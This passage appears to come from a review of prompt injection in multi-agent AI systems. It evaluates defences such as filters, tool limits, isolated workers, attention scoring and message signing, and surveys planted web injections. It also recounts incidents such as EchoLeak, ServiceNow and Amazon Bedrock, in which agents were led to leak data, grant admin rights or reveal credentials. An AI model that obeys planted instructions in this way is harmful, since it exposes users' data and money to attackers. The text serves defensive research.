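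The filter on tool output blocked all 150 attacks, 30 on each of five models, but only two of them had worked without it. Between agents, the filter on the planner's instructions rarely blocked anything, the filter on the combined answers blocked nothing, and the filter on the workers' output blocked between 11 and 30 of 30 attempts, depending on the attack and the model. An attempt to push all the workers towards one answer succeeded in two of 30 runs on Llama, both with and without the filters.

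The failure on reworded attacks is the most worrying result for multi-agent systems, because subagents routinely reword what they read. A filter that uses a language model may cope better. One stopped all the reworded attacks on the two open models, but 43% still succeeded on GPT-5. The team tested this filter only on the user's input.

Hossain and colleagues also traced what stopped each attack. Without their own filters, none of 90 attacks through tools and memory succeeded on GPT-5, but the filter in Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, had stopped 54 of them. They call this "borrowed safety" because a developer who moves an agent to another provider can lose it without noticing. In a system that mixes models from several providers, some agents may have such a filter and others may not. Naik and colleagues' experiments showed how much damage one weak subagent can do.

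### Limits on each agent's tools

Before the agent reads any outside text, ToolFilter has a model decide which tools the user's request needs and removes the rest. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 30.7% to 8.3% with little loss of usefulness. It was about as effective on AgentLure, but the agent completed only 65% of tasks instead of 92.5%, because the model can't tell from a vague request which tools the task will need. ToolFilter also can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as one that sends a payment to the wrong account.

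A tool limit doesn't depend on wording, tags or provenance, so it holds just as firmly when the injected text comes from another agent. However, limiting one agent doesn't limit the system. If T_i is the set of tools that agent i can call, an injection that takes over agent i can potentially use

T_i ∪ T_j ∪ T_k ∪ …

where j, k and so on are the agents that act on its messages, directly or through others.

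Some products already set separate limits for each agent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes subagents that have their own context windows, tools and permissions and return only a summary to the main agent. The stated purpose is to keep search results and logs from filling the main conversation. Separate permissions limit what a misled subagent can do itself, but the main agent still reads its summary.

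### Design patterns and isolated workers

In 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed design patterns that restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text. In one pattern, the agent settles its plan before reading the text. Another separates the model that reads from the model that acts, as Willison had suggested. Paul and Nandy object that the patterns protect individual agents but don't cover cases where one agent's output becomes another's trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues' theorem supports this objection, but such restrictions can still work if developers apply them to the whole system, as multi-CaMeL does.

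In the single-agent tests, setting a plan in advance or checking it worked fairly well but made the agents somewhat less useful. DRIFT's figures are in the table. ACE, which first turns the user's request into an abstract plan, let through 11.6% of AgentLure's attacks and completed 80% of tasks.

AgentSys lets the main agent decide each step as it goes, but uses separate worker agents to read tool results. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields should be returned, such as a name and an email address. A short-lived worker agent that hasn't seen the user's request then reads the raw result in its own context window and fills in the fields. If the worker tries to call a tool that changes something, a validator model first compares the call with the user's request and the list of earlier calls. If the validator rejects the call, another model call deletes passages that look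 like instructions, and the worker starts again.

The arrangement closely resembles an orchestrator with subagents, so it is a useful test of a narrow channel between agents. On AgentDojo, attack success fell to 0.8% and the agent completed as many tasks as before, but it used about four times as many tokens. Wen and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed |
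|---|---|---|
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Validator and cleaning, no isolation | 8.6% | 62.5% |

In AgentSys, isolation provides most of the security, and the other parts recover usefulness that isolation alone would lose. One reason isolation helps is that an ordinary agent rereads everything at every step. On undefended tasks with four tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time if it arrived in the first tool result, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. AgentSys discards the raw text along with the worker that read it.

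Attacks that the team adapted to the design succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in banking tasks. The remaining weakness is free text, because a field meant for a name can hold other text. The paper describes the returned values as validated against the requested fields, but the main agent checks only that the answer is a valid JSON object.

### Scoring messages by attention

Software can also score each message between agents and drop those that seem untrustworthy. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built a scorer called A-Trust around a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B. Models like this have attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on the others. For a message of n tokens, A-Trust computes for every head

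(α_1 × α_2 × … × α_n)^(1/n)

where α_i is the attention that the last token gives to the message's i-th token. It averages each head's values over the model's layers, and six simple classifiers then estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For factual claims that A-Trust can't settle, another model searches the web.

The team tested A-Trust on groups of agents answering science, maths, programming and general questions. It caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of harmless ones. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. In a physics test with four agents, an attacker who intercepted and altered messages made the system refuse 94.6% of questions, and A-Trust reduced this to 23.5%. Another attack, which corrupted one agent's instructions, raised the error rate from 39.6%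 to 68.3%, and A-Trust brought it back to 47.9%.

Scoring takes 0.41 seconds per message. He et al. state that the defence lowers accuracy by less than 2% when there is no attack, but their results show larger losses, up to 4.1 percentage points on programming tasks.

These attacks caused refusals and wrong answers rather than unauthorised payments or leaks, and the six scores don't measure whether a message asks for something nobody authorised. A clear, relevant and well-written request to pay an attacker could pass all six. The team didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, arguing that such attackers would need access to the scoring system. This argument is weak because an attacker could build a close copy of that system from the model's public weights and the data and code linked in the paper.

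A-Trust can also remove an agent if the scorer flags over 80% of its messages across 20 questions. This rule caught every malicious agent in the tests and no harmless ones. But removing an agent would not help when the attack comes from a poisoned website, because the agent itself is not malicious and its replacement would read the same page.

### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy tested several defences together on a system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five agents that retrieve filings, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The researchers defined 14 routes of attack and prepared 50 payloads for each. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three. At the start, the agents'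 only protection was an instruction in their system prompts to reject unauthorised requests.

They then added four defences, separately and together:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of earlier contributors to each message, and agents set aside unsigned messages.
- Boundary filtering checks the format and length of every message entering or leaving an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
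- Tool limits give each agent access only to the tools its role requires, enforced outside the model.
- Anomaly detection watches which agents talk to each other and flags unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
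| Boundary filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Tool output was the most dangerous channel, ahead of messages between agents. Filtering worked well against attacks through tool output, but attacks through messages between agents still succeeded at exactly the same rate, 31%, even though the filter inspected those messages too. This would be the clearest evidence that a single-agent defence can fail between agents, but the unchanged rate is puzzling because one of the four message routes relies on very long messages, which the filter's length limit is meant to block. Paul and Nandy don't explain the result.

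Tool limits also left the message rate unchanged. They reportedly stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, so the remaining successful attacks must have either used permitted tools or corrupted results. Anomaly detection worked best against attacks on the orchestrator. It would probably struggle with boundary laundering, in which an ordinary message goes to its usual recipient.

The combined figures contain an error. Weighted by the number of routes, the starting rates average 31.2%, as the paper states. The same calculation for all four defences gives

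(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

but the paper reports 4.2%. The simple average for user input and tool output is 4.2%, and the paper describes the remaining successes as coming through those two channels, so the published figure may leave out the others. The mistake understates the defences' effect.

Some other averages, 2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2%, can't come only from 50 attempts on each of four routes, because an average of those would be a multiple of 0.5%. They must come from further runs or calculations that the paper doesn't describe.

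All three models are from 2024, and taking the worst result of the three for each route overstates the risk for a system that runs on one of them. Paul and Nandy revised payloads that failed against the system prompts, but kept the set fixed when they added the defences. Only the starting rates therefore reflect attacks adapted to the target, which makes the defences look more effective than they are. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better. They report a delay of 4.7% and a false alarm rate of 2.3% for the filter's classifier, but not how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed.

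### What a signature proves

Message signing had the largest effect on messages between agents, but the reason given for that effect doesn't hold up. A valid signature proves that a particular agent sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show where the agent got the content. If the subagent that compares caterers repeats a line from a website, its report still carries a valid signature.

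Paul and Nandy argue that signing stops three of the four message routes because injected text can't forge a signature. But in one of those three, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which the system would sign like any other. Signing could still have produced the measured drop if the test inserted payloads into the channel as unsigned messages, but Paul and Nandy don't specify how the payloads arrived. The average success rate of 2.8% also doesn't fit their explanation. The fourth route succeeded 28% of the time, so the average would be 7% if signing stopped the other three completely and left that one alone.

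Signing is the right defence against someone who can alter or insert messages in transit, like the interceptor in the A-Trust tests. The record of earlier contributors could do more, but only if it lists the website as well as the agents, and only if the receiving agent's software restricts what text from those sources may influence, as Multi-CaMeL's labels do.

ARGUS keeps a comparable record for a single agent, tracking where each piece of text came from and which action brought it in. Before the agent changes anything, model-based checkers trace details such as an account number back to their sources. They block the action if it lacks legitimate supporting evidence or goes beyond the user's request. ARGUS used 24% more tokens on AgentLure.

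AgentLure includes 40 attacks delivered in another agent's handover message. Only one got past ARGUS at first. After the testers rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of the defence, six (15%) got past it, while no other type of attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. Weng and colleagues say this is because handovers routinely contain claims about what someone wanted or authorised earlier. Forty attempts are too few to be sure, but the explanation is plausible, and it fits the orchestrator's difficulty in checking what its subagents tell it.

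One of the successful attacks used a forged invoice that was the only evidence of whom to pay. Every step from the invoice to the payment was consistent, so ARGUS did not block it. Weng and colleagues suggest signing records and checking who issued them. Requiring a signature from the company that supposedly issued the invoice would have exposed the forgery, but a signature from the agent that read it would not.

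## Web surveys and incident reports from systems in use

Researchers, or contestants they invited, wrote nearly all the attacks described so far. Their results show what can go wrong in an agent, but not how often people attempt attacks outside tests. Surveys of the public web provide some evidence of this by counting instructions that people have planted for AI systems to read. Reports about particular products add more, although most describe an experiment by a security company.

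### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for set phrases because running a language model over every page would have cost too much. They collected phrases typical of prompt injection from research papers and industry reports, then added variants, for a total of 3,963.

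The search produced 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and articles that only quoted an injection. Two reviewers grouped matches that shared the same phrase and surroundings, looked at examples, and kept those that functioned as an instruction to a model. They accepted every match in a response header, a technical field that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. This shortcut is reasonable because tutorials aren't written in headers. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches.

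The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. The extra cases help describe what people plant, but not how common injections are, because the team retrieved only pages that already contained one of the phrases.

In Common Crawl, the injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread, which seems too strong for those figures. They also call the figures a lower bound, which is fair because a phrase search misses injections in images, in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl leaves out most pages that require a login, and a site could show an injection only to visitors it takes for AI agents.

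The search method also affects which kinds of injection turn up. The paper reports that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, which is unsurprising because many of the search phrases tell a model to drop its earlier instructions. A search for those phrases could miss the line on the caterer's website, which only asks AI systems to recommend the business, and the near-target injections that did so well in Gong and colleagues' tests.

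Just 54 wordings account for 95% of the 15,387 cases. Four of the ten most common wordings each appear on a single host, while another appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. Those 1,018 hosts may therefore reflect one piece of shared software or one company's settings rather than separate decisions.

The injections were often old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure covers only injections still present in October 2025, so it doesn't show how long a typical one lasts. When the team rechecked the injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third were gone.

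### Who plants the instructions, and why

Website operators placed most of the injections on their own sites. In Common Crawl, operators placed 80.6% of them, contributors to a platform, such as employers posting job adverts, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%.

To identify the injections' aims, Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts by meaning and labelled each group by hand. The next table covers the combined data. One injection can have several aims, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

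| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often seem to go together. With only 2,042 hosts in total, the counts for each kind mean that at least 1,617 hosts had both. Many site owners are probably trying to ruin the output of programs that copy their content. Planting an instruction that makes a model print nonsense is a crude way to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Websites have long made that request with a file called robots.txt, but AI agents don't reliably respect it.

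More clearly hostile injections were rare. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, 157 of the disruptive injections contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or databases. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, like the doctored CV in the NCSC's example.

Google came to a similar view in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande. They searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each match looked out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often teaching material about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI search, requests for AI agents to go away, and guidance on how to summarise the page. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files of anyone whose assistant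 obeyed. Brunner and colleagues thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

They also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google gave no counts, so the increase might be from 2,500 cases to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and an increase of eight cases could easily be chance. Both surveys searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases, so they have the same gaps and aren't independent.

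Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's scan and a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint. The article describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. Growth is plausible, but one page in 124,000 is still a very small share.

### How models respond to the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether injections found on real web pages work. They took 100 different injections, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four formats: plain text, HTML (the code behind a page), the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. That made 5,200 trials, and the team read every reply. The open models came in three sizes. The last column counts runs that ended in an error,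 mostly because the page was too long for the model.

| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6% (1.8% excluding runs that ended in an error). In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway, which fits the earlier evidence that recognising an injection isn't enough to resist it.

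Models followed injections more often in plain text (3.9%) than in HTML or a snapshot (1.1%) or in the complete response (0.2%), although over a quarter of the runs with complete responses ended in an error. Khodayari and colleagues explain that a page's code contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the passage looks like an ordinary sentence. A subagent's report in plain prose would also remove them, so an orchestrator may be less able to recognise planted text than the subagent that opened the page, but Khodayari and colleagues did not test this.

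The plain-text rate may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally drops its headers and comments, where many of the injections were, so some of those trials may have contained no injection. Stray instructions are easy to ignore when summarising. The models had no tools, so following an injection might mean no more than answering in German.

### From planted text to harm

Counts of planted text say little about the damage it does. Suppose agents read planted text i a total of n_i times, obey it with probability p_i, and do real damage with probability d_i when they obey. The expected number of harmful actions is then

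Σ_i n_i × p_i × d_i

A survey counts the terms in this sum but doesn't measure their size. A page that no agent visits has n = 0, and a thousand pages with instructions to write nonsense each have a d close to zero, unless somebody relies on the output. One malicious email sent to an assistant that can read a company's files could add more to the sum than all of those pages, and it would never appear in Common Crawl. The 5,200 trials give a rough value of p for models that summarise pages, but neither survey estimated n or d.

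Security companies have found planted text with more obviously criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails found by Barracuda that try to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. These reports are better evidence of intent than most of what the surveys found, but they still describe attempts, which can fail at any of the three factors in the sum.

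Products that screen prompts for attacks provide another kind of count. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point recorded about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of all the prompts it observed. That level is hard to interpret, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would give the same figure even if there were no attacks, and Google's experience shows that harmless text easily sets off a search for injections. False alarms don't explain the rise as easily, unless Check Point changed its detector or began to observe different customers.

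### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the company's emails and documents. An outsider could exploit it by sending the employee a single email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the text could make it leak private details to the sender, potentially including anything it could read on the employee's behalf. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

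Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install when the flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in practice.

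Copilot had protections, including a classifier for prompt injections and restrictions on links and images in its answers, but Aim's researchers got past all of them. The attack was possible because Copilot read a stranger's email and the company's private files in the same context window, and could produce answers that sent data out of the company.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send information out. He had already seen the basic attack behind EchoLeak in a dozen products, though usually the victim had to click a link.

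EchoLeak exploited a real flaw in a real product, but the only people known to have used it were the researchers who reported it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and write that someone had weaponised a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Their own timeline shows that this description is misleading.

News coverage often blurs the same distinction. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, refers to "four July attacks", but all four were research findings. One of them also isn't clearly a prompt injection. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could set off built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome by imitating a user's click, because the software never checked whether the click was genuine. Programmers can fix this ordinary software mistake without making the model better at telling instructions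 from data.

### ServiceNow: a planted ticket and a second agent

EchoLeak involved one assistant, so no text passed between agents. A case involving several agents became public in November 2025. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can read and update those records. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, tested what happens when a ticket contains planted instructions.

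Costello wrote the ticket from the account of an employee who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise it. The text planted in the ticket caused this agent to enlist a more powerful one, and the contents of a confidential ticket ended up in the employee's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to send records out by email.

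This was a researcher's demonstration, but the attack spread from one agent to another, since the second agent acted on a request that began as text in a ticket. The design closely resembles Naik and colleagues' OMNI-LEAK experiment, but Costello used agents that a company can buy.

The causes lay largely in how the product was set up. Its agents act with the privileges of whoever started the task, not those of whoever wrote the text they are reading. By default, ServiceNow also grouped agents on the same channel into a team and let them find each other, often without the customer realising. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

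ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello didn't dispute this, but told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". The demonstration worked only because the agents could use their tools without approval. The recommended remedies don't depend on the model. Customers can require a person to approve powerful actions, and can put agents that read tickets in a different team from agents that change records.

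### Amazon Bedrock: a user's message and a guardrail

Companies use Amazon Bedrock to build their own agents, including systems with a supervisor and several collaborators (Amazon's names for an orchestrator and its subagents). In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* (April 2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked a sample application that Amazon provides for training. The application has a supervisor and three collaborators that advise on energy use, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model.

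The attacker in this test was a legitimate user typing into the chatbot, so this was direct prompt injection. The researchers got collaborator agents to describe their confidential instructions and tools, and made one open a support ticket demanding a refund and free credits for the attacker. They ran the test in their own accounts, so no company lost money.

The attacker's words crossed an agent boundary here when the supervisor passed them to a collaborator. The request came from a user and reached the collaborator as a user's request, so its provenance wasn't lost as it is when a subagent summarises a web page. The system lacked a check on whether this user was entitled to what they asked for.

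Amazon's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks was off during these tests. When the researchers turned it on, it stopped all the attacks, and they reported no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a competing kind of protection, so its finding that Amazon's guardrail was enough is somewhat more credible. But Unit 42 doesn't describe any attempt to adapt the attacks to the guardrail, and many defences have looked better than they were when tested only against fixed attacks.

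The two attacks were too different to show that Amazon's filter works and ServiceNow's doesn't. Unit 42 put its text in the user's own message, which is the easiest place to screen, whereas Costello's text was in a ticket that an agent was supposed to read.

### One agent's permissions over all the others

A demonstration from October 2026 shows how an injection can affect many agents without one agent misleading another. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, describes an attack by researchers at Zenity Labs on AgentCore, another Amazon service for running agents. The researchers injected instructions into one publicly accessible agent and got it to reveal its cloud credentials. By default, those credentials gave access to every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could then read the other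 agents' private conversations, copy their code and alter their memories.

The damage spread to the other agents through the credentials alone, so no injected text had to pass to them from the first agent. Narrower permissions would therefore have contained the damage, but Multi-CaMeL, message signing and filters between agents would not have. An attacker who can alter an agent's memory could then plant instructions there, but that would be a second injection, not the spread of the first. The summary is secondhand and brief, so its details may be unreliable.

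### A cloud company's own injection

The clearest case of real use came from a company, Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer in China reported that its official command-line tool had begun to return strange errors, some containing several pages of English text addressed to the AI agent running the tool. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own instructions and tools.

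On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such responses. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's high rate of requests, and promised not to return them as prompts in future. A high request rate doesn't explain why the developer had received the text even after a single request. One other forum user tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't.

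The developer supplied none of the information. There is no evidence that anyone else's agent supplied any, though Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. The text went from a tool to one agent, so it didn't pass between agents.

This resembles the 3,096 injections that Khodayari and colleagues classed as attempts to detect AI bots, except that it came through a tool the developer had good reason to trust. The developer confirmed that the responses carried a valid certificate for the company's own domain. Like a signature on a message between agents, the certificate correctly identified the sender but did not show that the content was safe.

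### Demonstrations, attacks and missing cases

The next table compares the five product cases.

| Case | Demonstration or real use | Did text pass from one agent to another? | Known harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | No | None |
| ServiceNow, 2025 | Demonstration | Yes | None reported |
| Bedrock sample application, 2026 | Demonstration | Yes, from a user's message | None |
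| Bedrock AgentCore, 2026 | Demonstration | No, credentials gave access | None reported |
| Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | Real use by the company | No | None known |

None of the five cases is a real attack in which planted text passed from one agent to another. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because five is a small number and the cases were not chosen to be representative.

Reports of this kind don't show how often an attack succeeds. Costello doesn't say how many versions of the ticket failed, so readers can't tell whether the first version worked or the fiftieth. Even a weak attack may work once in enough attempts, and one success is enough for a striking article. The public competitions at least recorded the failures. Researchers seldom publish their failed attacks on products, so the products in the news aren't necessarily the weakest ones.

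Many of the reports also come from companies that sell a remedy. In its account of the ServiceNow tests, AppOmni recommends its own product, AgentGuard, which AppOmni (2025) announced on 19 November, the same month the findings became public. Unit 42's article also promotes Palo Alto Networks' products. The affected companies confirmed the main facts in the EchoLeak, ServiceNow and Bedrock cases, but the commercial interest gives the researchers a reason to choose alarming examples and to describe a risky setting as a new class of threat. The affected companies have the opposite incentive, so ServiceNow's description of the behaviour as intended isn't neutral either.

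Successful attacks can go unreported too. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. A company that discovers a theft may not publicise it, or may never trace it to a prompt injection. Boundary laundering would make tracing harder still. If a caterer's website misled the office manager's agents, the payment record would show an orchestrator acting on a report from its own subagent. Unless the system had recorded where the information in that report came from, an investigator might never look at the website.
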